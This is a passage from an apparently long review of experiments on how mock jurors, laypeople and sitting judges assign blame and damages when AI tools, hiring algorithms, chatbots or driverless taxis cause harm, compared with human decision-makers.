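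The researchers also chose figures that favored the defense. If only 5 percent of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the patient's lawyer, rather than the doctor's, would want jurors to know. But high false-alarm rates do seem to be a problem in practice. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

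A 50 percent false-alarm rate makes a radiologist's disagreement with the AI more understandable, but it is not a complete excuse. Half of the warnings are still correct, so a careful radiologist should examine every flagged scan closely before ruling out a bleed, and the rate doesn't show that the radiologist did so.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, examined how the radiologist had worked. In it, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

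In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Among mock jurors given the single-reading version, 74.7 percent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent of those given the two-reading version. The first figure is close to the earlier result for a bleed that the AI caught, and the second is close to the result for a case with no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that both studies used the same hypothetical case, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

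Oddly, the radiologist looked better to participants after missing the same bleed twice than after missing it once. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for extra effort, or for forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the radiologist who gave an independent opinion also looked at the scan more often. Testing a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would help separate them. Which explanation is right matters to hospitals, because recording a quick first impression takes much less time than two full readings.

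### Whether using AI raises a doctor's liability overall

A radiologist who misses something that the AI caught is in a worse position in front of a jury, but AI may also reduce the number of things radiologists miss. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk depends on the chance of harming a patient as well as the chance of being held liable afterwards. To illustrate this with the brain-bleed results, suppose that radiologists working without AI would miss 100 bleeds, and that every one led to a trial. Patients would win 56.3 percent of the trials, or about 56. Now suppose the AI flags 80 of those bleeds and the radiologists accept 60 of the warnings. They still miss 20 bleeds that the AI caught and 20 that it did not. Patients would win 72.9 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, or about 25 trials in total. The radiologists would lose a larger share of their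 trials but far fewer trials overall.

The 80 and the 60 are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms. A doctor who wrongly accepts a warning of a brain bleed might withhold t-PA from a stroke patient who needs it. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed findings, so their results don't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm from the AI. The cancer experiments suggest that jurors might be fairly forgiving, since mock jurors rated doctors who accepted bad advice as more reasonable than doctors who rejected good advice.

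Radiologists disagree with AI less often as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. If jurors are harsher on unusual conduct, as Prentice and Koehler found, a doctor who overrules the AI could face more blame as fewer colleagues do the same. Tobia and colleagues also expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use spreads, because their participants tended to see a decision as reasonable when they thought most doctors would have made it.

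## Experiments on discrimination and other decisions made by organisations

Many organizations let software screen job applicants, set prices or sort patients. If the software treats people badly, the public may blame the organization less than if an employee had done the same. Experiments on hiring partly support this, although participants in most driving experiments blamed the machine more.

### Discrimination without a prejudiced employee

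Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and says it never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies based on this kind of case.

In their main story, a technology company called AeonTech receives many applications from women for engineering jobs but hires almost none of them. An auditor traces the problem to the first round of screening, where applications are rated from one to five stars. A human-resources specialist rates them in one version, and a self-learning algorithm does in the other. In both versions, women systematically get lower ratings than men. Among 770 Americans, outrage averaged 61 on a 100-point scale when the algorithm had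 discriminated and 73 when the specialist had. The gap, 0.42 standard deviations, is about as large as those in the driving experiments but in the opposite direction.

People were probably less outraged by the algorithm because they see less prejudice in software. Participants rated the algorithm or the specialist on traits such as sexism and dislike of women. The algorithm averaged 59 and the specialist 75. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the gap in outrage disappeared.

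The same people gave both ratings, so that adjustment cannot prove that perceived prejudice caused the outrage. Bigman and colleagues therefore varied the apparent motive by telling some participants who had programmed the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.9 for a human and 5.5 for an algorithm of unknown origin. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.8 when its programmers worked for a company known for hostility to women, and fell to 5.0 when they worked for one founded by women that treated both sexes equally. People may have attributed the programmers' motives to the software, or they may have just disliked the sexist company.

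Another study fits the theory less well. Describing the algorithm as humanlike raised its prejudice rating from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike description also makes people more forgiving, which would match the leniency passengers showed toward the simulated car Iris.

The main result held for race and age discrimination and in a UK sample of about 1,500 people, with gaps between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. It also held among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies. The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology seems unlikely to explain it.

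However, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the reverse at a conference, in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between research teams is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. If the public comes to see algorithms as sexist, the theory about motives predicts that the gap in outrage will shrink or reverse.

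### Anger at the company, and liability

Outrage at a biased decision can differ from outrage at the company responsible. In another study, Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at AeonTech before and after revealing the discrimination. At first, outrage averaged 24 if the company screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 if it used a person, so some people objected to the algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. Afterwards the averages were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. Outrage at the company rose less when the algorithm discriminated, but it did not end up lower than when a person did.

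The company did slightly better when participants compared two employers side by side. They judged a discriminating company less negatively if it had used an algorithm (an average of 54 against 60). But when the hiring process had favored women, they gave the company using the algorithm less credit (42 against about 50). Automating hiring may therefore reduce both the blame an employer receives for bad results and the praise it receives for good ones to some extent.

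Using an algorithm benefited the firm most in the study that most closely resembled a lawsuit. In it, 225 men were told that women whose applications AeonTech had rejected were suing the company for intentional discrimination under Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had.

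Participants had read that the women needed to show intentional prejudice, so those who saw less prejudice in an algorithm were following the rule they had been given. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that most real algorithmic discrimination would not meet this American requirement of intent. But American law also allows some claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, and the study did not test those. Its all-male sample is another limitation. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm's sexism than by a person's, while the difference among women was borderline.

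### Technical failure and human error

Prejudice cannot explain the results of two studies that Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg published in 2004, in which people held an organization more responsible for a human error than for a technical failure. According to *Psychology of Blame*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, participants in one study read a made-up newspaper report about a train collision that had injured scores of people, which the report attributed to either a technical failure or the driver. The other study took place during a real internet outage at the researchers' university, and its questionnaires attributed the outage to either a computer fault or a person.

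Naquin and Kurtzberg's explanation is that human error leads to more "if only" thoughts. Most people find it easier to imagine the train driver paying attention than a faulty part working. Morris, Moore and Sim, in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, similarly found that "if only" thoughts often focus on what a person did, and that people who have had such a thought often choose remedies aimed at human error. Yet technical failures can usually be traced to human decisions too, since, as Aerossurance points out, somebody specified, designed and maintained the equipment.

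This result need not contradict Liu and Du's driving experiment, in which a malfunctioning car and its manufacturer received more blame than an inattentive driver, because the studies asked about different defendants. Naquin and Kurtzberg asked about the organization that ran the trains or the network, which had probably bought its equipment from someone else, while Liu and Du asked about the manufacturer. A technical failure may reduce blame for the company that uses a machine while increasing it for the company that built it. If so, a taxi firm that buys finished driverless cars might receive less blame, but a firm that writes its own driving software would not.

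"If only" thinking could also work differently in the two settings. People may imagine a human at the wheel of a driverless car, but nobody imagines a person doing the job of a network server. Such thinking could then lead people to blame the machine less in one case and more in the other. Researchers could test both explanations with a single crash story by asking about the operator and the manufacturer separately and varying how common driverless vehicles are in the story.

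### Explanations, developers and users

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of how people blame an AI system, its developer and the organization using it. In one study, a technology firm's AI rejects a woman's job application. Depending on the version, the AI gives no reason, says she lacks experience, or says it rejected her because she is a woman.

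In this experiment, an ordinary explanation from the AI did not change how much participants blamed anyone, although some scholars hope that such explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible. A sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the firm but not for the AI, which fits the idea that people do not expect software to have prejudices of its own.

The other two studies were set in a hospital. Taylor arrives with symptoms of a serious illness, and the AI classifies the case as not critical. Eight hours later, Taylor either receives medication or has died without proper care. When Taylor died, participants blamed the AI and the developer slightly more, and the hospital considerably more. A discriminatory explanation again had its largest effect on blame for the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since the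 developer shapes how the system makes decisions and the hospital chooses to rely on it for patients.

If jurors reason the same way, the evidence they hear could change how they divide fault between the two companies. Proof that the system used sex or race would count most against the developer, and proof of severe injury would count against the organization using it. The division can matter a good deal under a 2026 Colorado law, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which divides fault in certain discrimination cases between developers and users of automated systems according to their relative fault.

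Participants disagreed about whether a machine can deserve blame, and their views on this affected their ratings of the AI far more than the explanation or the harm did. Those who wrote that the system itself was at fault blamed it about 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, so there was no sign that blaming the AI shifted blame away from the developer. They blamed the organization using the AI no more than others did, so they were not simply harsher in general.

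None of the stories had a version in which a nurse or a recruiter made the same decision. The studies therefore show how people divide blame once an AI is involved, but not whether the hospital would have been better off if a human had decided.

### Why hiring differs from a car crash

A recruiter who consistently marks women down seems to do so on purpose, whereas a driver who hits a pedestrian almost never meant to. Replacing the recruiter with software therefore removes an apparent motive, while replacing the driver with a self-driving car removes only an ordinary lapse of attention. As a result, people could blame the software less than the recruiter and the self-driving car more than the driver, even if they felt the same about both machines.

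César Hidalgo and others, whose experiments included the self-driving car and the falling tree, compared physical injury with unfairness. Participants judged machines more harshly than humans in stories about injury, but judged humans more harshly in stories about unfairness. Differences in how intentional the actions seemed explained most of the result for unfairness, but not the result for injury. Expectations about competence, or the strangeness of a driverless car, may matter more for injury.

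Bail decisions provide another test because they can harm someone without suggesting ill will. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real defendants' records from Florida. In one study, 200 people judged advisers to a court, and in another, 194 people judged the final decision-makers. Each person saw four cases handled by a human and four handled by an AI. Some cases involved a defendant who committed another crime after being released on bail, or one kept in jail who would not have reoffended.

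Participants thought that humans had a greater duty to get the decision right, but they assigned humans and AI similar levels of blame, causal responsibility and liability. They also expected both to justify their decisions. This is roughly what the theory about motives predicts when nobody appears prejudiced. However, people who judge humans and machines side by side may try to be consistent, which could hide a difference. Avery's participants, who read about only one kind of adviser, put more of the fault on a judge who had followed an AI.

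Unlike the person hurt in a crash, most of AeonTech's victims can't be identified, because the audit shows that women lost jobs but not which women would have been hired. A pattern across hundreds of applications is also better evidence of motive than a single rejection, at least when a human is responsible, but with software it may suggest only bad data.

The hospital studies show that blame rises when a named patient dies, but not whether an identifiable victim changes the difference in blame between humans and machines. To find out, researchers would need to compare blame for a human and an algorithm in stories about one rejected woman and in stories about a hiring pattern, each with and without signs of prejudice.

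### Punishing people who delegate

When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether they can in an experiment with real money.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's to determine another participant's bonus. For some, the delegate was another person in the room. For the rest, it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The participant whose bonus was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and whether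 the answer was right.

| Whose wrong answer cost the bonus | Average reward to the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Their own, when they could have used a machine | €0.85 |
| The machine's | €1.30 |
| Their own, when they could have used another person | €0.73 |
| The other person's | €0.83 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person, because only the difference between the first two amounts was statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they did not directly test whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

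On average, the decision-makers received a reward even after a failure, so the experiment measured generosity as much as punishment. They also did not seem to expect that delegating to the machine would protect them from punishment. About 56 percent delegated to it and 46 percent to a person, not a significant difference. Gogoll and Uhl had earlier found that people were reluctant to let machines do tasks that affected someone else's money.

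In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied how people punish others for knowingly acting selfishly. Some of the selfish people had received advice from an AI or a person, and others had received none. Evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish them. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, evaluators punished those advised to be selfish less and those advised to be generous more. They thought people who followed selfish advice were more responsible when it came from an AI than from a person, but did not punish them more.

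A questionnaire about responsibility could therefore suggest a difference that disappears when punishment costs money. The result also suggests that ignoring a system's good advice may be riskier for an organization than following its bad advice. Mock jurors in the medical studies were similarly hard on doctors who rejected sound recommendations.

### Chatbots and AI agents

Chatbots and AI agents, which can carry out tasks, often have a developer, a company that offers them to the public and a user who gives the instructions. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies for errors, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they discussed who was responsible.

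In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user lower causality ratings when the story also included a developer, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They judged a developer who had ignored evaluation results for profit about the same as one who had never run the evaluations. If jurors judged the same way, a company would gain little protection by avoiding tests that might produce incriminating results.

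In lawsuits over chatbots, a court cannot assign fault to the software. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would have given it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Each participant judged two stories. In the kidnapping story, a woman's TikTok videos make it possible to clone a voice, and her husband fails to check whether the emergency is real.

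Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. Depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company, in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI.

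This can cost the victim money. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and a juror first puts 50 percent of the fault on the company, 20 percent on the AI, 20 percent on the user and 10 percent on the victim. If the AI's share goes to the company, the company owes $70,000. If it goes to the victim, the victim's total compensation falls from $90,000 to $70,000. If it goes to a user who has no money, and each defendant pays only its own share, the victim can collect $50,000.

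Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about rules that make compensation change abruptly at a certain percentage of fault, and showed them what each division of fault would mean in dollars. Few moved their answers across the threshold. Those who did explained the change without mentioning the rule or the money.

Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the victim collect the full award from any defendant who deployed or used generative AI carelessly. This would solve the problem of a user who cannot pay. It would help less when blame shifts to the victim, because the victim's own share of the blame would still reduce the award.

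## Experiments with sitting judges

Judges decide some injury cases without a jury. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave the Yellow Cab case to 967 trial judges from the United States and Canada. The judges were harsher on the driverless taxi than on a human driver, in both fault and damages, despite legal training that might make them more even-handed about machines than the public is. This appears to be the only experiment so far in which sitting judges have decided a case about harm caused by a machine.

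The researchers recruited the judges at training conferences, where each filled in a short questionnaire before a talk whose title did not reveal the subject. They are confident that over 90 percent of those present took part. This avoids a common problem with surveys, where people with strong views on the subject, in this case self-driving cars, may be the most eager to reply.

Not all of these judges were used to car-accident cases. The 361 Texans, more than a third of the total, had just won election and had no experience on the bench. The New York group consisted of family court judges, and many of the Ohio judges handled divorces or juvenile cases.

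### A nine-point gap in fault

In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman after glare fooled its driver or, in the driverless version, its sensors. The judges then divided the fault between the woman and the taxi company, Yellow Cab.

On average, the judges put 52 percent of the fault on Yellow Cab when the taxi was driverless and 43 percent when a person was driving. Based on the published test statistic, the gap is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, about the same as in most of the driving experiments with laypeople. The judges' sex, politics and years of experience made no significant difference.

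A nine-point difference in the share of fault a judge assigns can decide whether the woman receives anything, because all three states bar plaintiffs who are more at fault than the defendant from recovering damages. If her losses come to $10,000, a judge who puts 52 percent of the fault on Yellow Cab awards her $5,200. A judge who puts 43 percent on the company awards her nothing, because she is then 57 percent at fault.

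These are averages, and each case depends on the judge who hears it. In the driverless version, 67 percent of judges put at least half of the fault on Yellow Cab, the taxi's owner, compared with 51 percent in the human version. With that share of the fault, the owner would owe the woman $5,000 or more. A company that ran both kinds of taxi would therefore pay at least that much about 30 percent more often for its driverless ones after the same accident.

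The questionnaire reminded the judges of the cut-off, and some may have decided first whether the woman deserved any money and then chosen percentages to match. Real juries may do something similar. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim in states with this cut-off than in states without one. But the cases in the two groups of states may have differed in other ways, and few of Nguyen's own mock jurors moved their answers across a threshold. If the judges did choose percentages to reach a result, the gap reflects both how much they wanted the woman to receive something and who they thought had been careless.

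### Brad, Bonnie and DeShawn

In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers named the human driver Brad to suggest a white man, Bonnie to suggest a white woman, or DeShawn to suggest a Black man.

| Who was driving | Judges | Average fault put on Yellow Cab | Judges who put at least half on Yellow Cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi itself | 161 | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 86 | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 98 | 43% | 49% |
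| Brad | 88 | 39% | 43% |

Judges assigned the company significantly more fault when the taxi was driverless than when Brad or DeShawn was driving. When Bonnie was driving, the company's share of fault did not differ significantly from its share in the driverless case. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that this reflects an old stereotype about women drivers, or a bias against women in a job that men have usually done.

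The evidence that judges treated Bonnie differently from the male drivers is weaker than the table suggests. Her average did not differ significantly from Brad's or DeShawn's either, so the study was too small to show whether judges treated her more like the machine or the men. The only significant difference between two human drivers was that more judges reached the 50 percent mark for Bonnie than for Brad. A single name may suggest an age or social class as well as a sex.

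Still, the size of the machine's disadvantage seems to depend on which human it is compared with, since the gap was 13 points for Brad and only 5 for Bonnie. If the difference between Brad and Bonnie is real, it is also a reason to doubt that the judges' percentages were careful assessments of who could have prevented the accident, because the story gave Bonnie no more warning of the glare than Brad.

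### Damages for the same injury

The second study was only about money. The 436 judges came from Texas, Ohio, New York, Canada and the federal courts. In this version the pedestrian is a 31-year-old software programmer, hit in a crosswalk two years earlier. He had a severe concussion and memory problems that lasted about a year. He still has a stiff neck, sometimes debilitating headaches, and numbness in his left hand when he types too long. He says the pain makes him short-tempered with his two children and often unable to play sports with them.

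Yellow Cab had accepted full liability, so the judges only had to decide how much to award the plaintiff for pain and suffering. The company argued that his injuries were not serious, and his doctors had not found a specific physical cause for his symptoms.

| | Driverless taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10th percentile | $10,000 | $0 |
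| 90th percentile | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |
| Judges who gave no figure | 43 of 215 | 54 of 221 |

The averages differ by $74,000, but the median award was the same in both groups. Rachlinski and Wistrich had summarized an earlier version of the research, with 933 judges, in which the averages were $340,000 and $243,000. Adding 34 judges shrank the gap from $97,000 to $74,000.

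To reduce the influence of the largest awards, the researchers analyzed the fourth root of each award. Measured in thousands of dollars, an award of $16,000 becomes 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 is 16. An award of $81,000 becomes 3 and one of $1 million becomes about 5.6, so the larger award counts for less than twice as much as the smaller one, instead of more than twelve times as much. The researchers tried several roots and chose the fourth because it brought the data closest to a bell curve, which standard methods assume.

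Many of the awards were zero, and taking a root leaves them at zero, so the researchers used a Tobit regression, which is designed for data that cannot go below some limit. It assumes that each judge has an underlying inclination to award money, which appears as a dollar figure when it is positive and as zero otherwise. The researchers also adjusted for the fact that judges from the same group tended to give similar awards. The New York judges, for instance, averaged $544,000 and the Canadian judges $118,000.

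Who was driving had a statistically significant effect in the regression. The average fourth root was 3.28 for the driverless taxi and 3.00 for the human driver, which convert back to about $116,000 and $81,000. The effect is probably less certain than the published p-value of 0.007 suggests, because adjustments for grouping tend to be unreliable when there are few groups.

Most of the difference seems to come from the judges who awarded nothing. If the two averages include these zeros, leaving them out gives roughly 3.46 and 3.43, or $143,000 and $139,000. Judges who awarded anything therefore gave fairly similar amounts, apart from a few very large awards, but judges were more likely to award the man nothing when a person had hit him. A Tobit regression cannot show this, because it assumes that the same inclination determines both whether a judge awards money and how much.

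More than a fifth of the judges, 97 in all, gave no figure, and many of them wrote that they needed more information. The proportion was similar in both versions, so the missing answers probably did not cause the gap. But the results cover only judges who were willing to put a figure on two years of pain after reading a page of text.

### Republican and Democratic judges

Among judges who reported their party, the 86 Republicans accounted for nearly all the gap in damages. Their awards averaged $365,000 when the taxi was driverless and $172,000 when a person was driving, with medians of $100,000 and $55,000. The 135 Democrats averaged $430,000 for the driverless taxi and $409,000 for the human driver, with a median of $100,000 in both versions.

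Republican judges awarded much less than Democratic judges for a human driver's mistake, but much of that restraint disappeared when the driver was a computer. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of who was driving depended on the judge's party. The evidence for it is too weak to support a theory about conservatism and new technology, or to guide a company's choice of where to operate. The interaction only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers also tested for interactions with sex and experience, which made it more likely that one would appear by chance. Party also made no difference to fault in the first study.

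The effect of the driverless taxi seemed to be smaller among judges who had served longer, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, the large number of new judges in the study may have made the effect look bigger than it would be among the judges who usually hear such cases.

### Why the damages result is harder to defend

Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the extra fault might be reasonable, because engineers have time to plan and a driver does not. They write in their summary that people "rightly expect more from technology firms than from an average human taxi driver".

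That argument would be stronger in a suit against the manufacturer. Yellow Cab is a taxi company, and the story gives no reason to think that it designed the sensors or that anyone had tested them badly. The judges also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates, which weakens the case for holding the machine to a higher standard. A judge could still think that a company should find out how its cars handle glare before sending them out with nobody on board. The extra fault is therefore defensible, but it depends partly on facts the judges had to assume.

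None of this reasoning applies to the programmer's headaches, which were the same whether a human or a machine was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich consider three explanations for the larger awards and favor the view that judges were biased against the technology.

One possible explanation is that the accident seemed worse to the judges, for any of the psychological reasons people might dislike harm from a machine. Laypeople react similarly. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite four experiments by Liu and Du, in which participants thought the victim of a crash should receive more compensation if automation caused it than if a person did.

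Judges may also have pictured only the human driver braking, and so imagined a harder impact from the driverless taxi. The story in the first study ruled this out by stating that the taxi did not brake, but the story in the second did not mention braking. This explanation is the most charitable to the judges. The company disputed how serious the man's injuries were and the doctors could not find their cause, so a judge who pictured a faster car might reasonably have been more willing to believe him. It would also fit the pattern of zeros, which suggests that judges differed mainly over whether he deserved any money for his complaints.

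The remaining explanation fits the figures less well than the other two. It is that judges blamed the company more for the driverless taxi and used the award to punish it, even though nobody had asked them to consider punitive damages. A wish to punish should have raised awards generally, but the judges who awarded something gave similar amounts in both versions. With only 30 zero awards in all, though, a few different answers could change this conclusion.

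The judges also had to imagine what happened after the collision. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an experiment in which people expected an automated vehicle to stop and call the police after a crash, and their view of the crash depended heavily on how the vehicle behaved afterwards. If some judges pictured an empty taxi driving on to its next passenger, they may have reacted as they would to a hit-and-run. It would have been easy to test both possibilities by adding a sentence saying that the taxi stopped and called an ambulance, and another giving its speed.

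### Whether judges reason like jurors

In cases that don't involve machines, judges seem to make many of the same mistakes as jurors, but perhaps less often. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and compared some of their answers with those of state judges. The laypeople misapplied the rules of negligence, especially when an accident was unlikely but very costly. They also penalized companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the risk it would remove, even though the risk-utility test calls for that comparison. Judges made fewer errors in setting damages and were less inclined to consider every risk unacceptable.

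However, *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, Viscusi's study of almost 100 judges, found that they too misinterpreted negligence rules and showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an accident as more predictable once it has happened. This bias could matter a good deal in a case like the taxi's, because testing for a flash from a mirrored building seems obvious only after somebody has been hit.

Researchers dispute how much better judges are than juries. Viscusi and Reid Hastie argued that judges handled punitive damages better, but the legal scholar Richard Lempert replied that their claims were either wrong or unsupported by their evidence. He argued that judges and jurors showed roughly equal hindsight bias once one allowed for differences in how the researchers had questioned them. The researchers also compared judges with individual jurors, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight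 bias than people deciding alone.

In a review of a book of some twenty jury experiments by Viscusi, Hastie and others, however, Neal Feigenson reports that punitive awards became larger and less predictable when people deliberated. The experiments also suggested that jurors often awarded punitive damages where judges would not, because jurors tended to ignore the instructions about when such damages are allowed. A firm may therefore have good reason to prefer a judge to a jury when punitive damages are at stake, even if the judge is no less likely to blame its machine.

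Nobody appears to have given judges and laypeople the same story about a machine, which would directly test whether legal training helps. The gap in fault is similar in size for both groups, which suggests that training does not help much. This comparison is rough, because the judges divided percentages of fault between a company and a pedestrian, while most laypeople rated blame on a scale.

Rachlinski and Wistrich advise judges to rely less on intuition and to write opinions explaining why a machine deserves different treatment. A written opinion would at least let an appeal court examine the reasoning, but writing it probably would not change the decision. In the researchers' earlier work, giving an explanation did not make judges rely less on misleading intuitions. They have also found that judges can sometimes overcome a bias when they know about it and are strongly motivated to avoid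 it.

### Optimism about the technology

Judges do not seem to dislike driverless cars in general. For *Next Stop*, Copp and Kemmelmeier (2021) held three lunchtime discussions in 2019 with about 30 judges attending courses in Reno, Nevada. Nearly all of them expected the cars to reduce traffic deaths substantially, and some looked forward to using one in old age. They also worried that new laws might target wealthy car makers when the maker of a component was more to blame.

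The judges may have sounded more favorable to driverless cars in the discussions than they are, since they were volunteers talking in front of colleagues. None of them had presided over a case about an autonomous vehicle, and they were reluctant to make general statements about liability without the facts of a case. But a judge can welcome driverless cars and still, without contradiction, judge one harshly when it hits somebody. Among laypeople, prior trust in the cars was a poor predictor of how much they blamed one after a crash. A manufacturer that surveyed judges' opinions of its technology might therefore learn little about how they would rule.

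Rachlinski and Wistrich also warn that judges may develop rules of law that hold driverless cars back, but their experiments did not test this. The judges found facts and set an award, as a jury would, and did not rule on whether strict liability should apply or which experts could testify. Copp and Kemmelmeier point out that when cars first shared the road with horses, judges could have blamed the cars for frightening the horses, but instead upheld the cars' right to use the road and expected carriage drivers to adapt.

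### Evidence from other countries

Only 33 of the 967 judges were Canadian, too few for a useful separate comparison, and all of them took part in the damages study. In other countries, people other than judges may also have much of the influence over court decisions. In Germany, for instance, the doctors who advise courts have great influence in malpractice cases, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no sign that these doctors penalized fellow doctors for following unusual AI advice.

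When Germany legalized automated vehicles, it doubled the maximum liability for death or injury. Rachlinski and Wistrich see a parallel to their results and take the increase as a sign that the government considers crashes involving these vehicles more serious. Lawmakers may have had a more practical aim, such as ensuring that victims could recover their full losses.

*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in South Korea, in which 6,200 lay adults acted as judges. Each watched short animated videos of six night-time accidents, divided the fault and set an award for pain and suffering. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine was driving, whether the driverless car had an advanced safety device such as an infrared camera, and whether it could avoid accidents better than a person or only as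 well as one. Judges in the Yellow Cab study did not learn what safety equipment the taxi had.

Some participants also watched a video explaining that liability encourages firms to invest in safety, and 2,000 others judged the same accidents without legal terms. Data collection ended in March 2026. The results should help to show whether the extra fault people assign to a machine depends on what it could have done to avoid the crash, and whether thinking in legal terms reduces that extra fault. However, the participants lacked a judge's training and experience.

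## What a trial adds to a questionnaire

Most participants in these experiments read a page or less, took its facts as given and answered alone. Real jurors may spend days listening to opposing lawyers, hear the law from a judge and then have to agree with one another. Any of these differences could widen or narrow the gap between blame for machines and blame for humans. Researchers have tested some of these effects, but mostly in cases that didn't involve machines.

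### Deliberation

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) compared the punitive damages decisions of more than 500 mock juries with what their members had wanted before discussion. The juries were drawn from over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Juries that set an amount in dollars tended to choose more than their median member had. The researchers call this a severity shift and think it happens because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made awards harder to predict. When people rated how severely to punish the defendant instead of naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

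A severity shift would widen a gap in dollar awards even if it raised awards in machine and human cases by the same proportion. Suppose jurors deciding alone would award $200,000 in punitive damages over a human driver's crash and $260,000 over a driverless car's. If discussion doubled both awards, the gap would grow from $60,000 to $120,000. The result for ratings is harder to apply because it depends on which way jurors lean beforehand. Discussion would widen the gap in ratings most if jurors leaned toward punishing the machine's maker but against punishing the human. If they leaned toward leniency in both cases, discussion might lower both ratings.

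Voting can also turn a small difference among jurors into a larger one among juries. Avery quotes Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 study of American juries, which concluded that the first ballot nearly always decides the verdict. Suppose 55 percent of jurors would find against a machine's maker and 45 percent against a human driver. A majority of twelve randomly chosen jurors would vote against the maker on the first ballot about 53 percent of the time, and against the driver about 26 percent.

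Something similar may have happened in Prentice and Koehler's malpractice experiment. Unconventional treatment raised the rate of negligence findings by about 16 percentage points among individual students and by 26 points among their juries. Majority votes in groups of five would have widened the gap to about 28 points even if no one had changed their mind. But the 211 students formed too few juries to show that the gap really widened.

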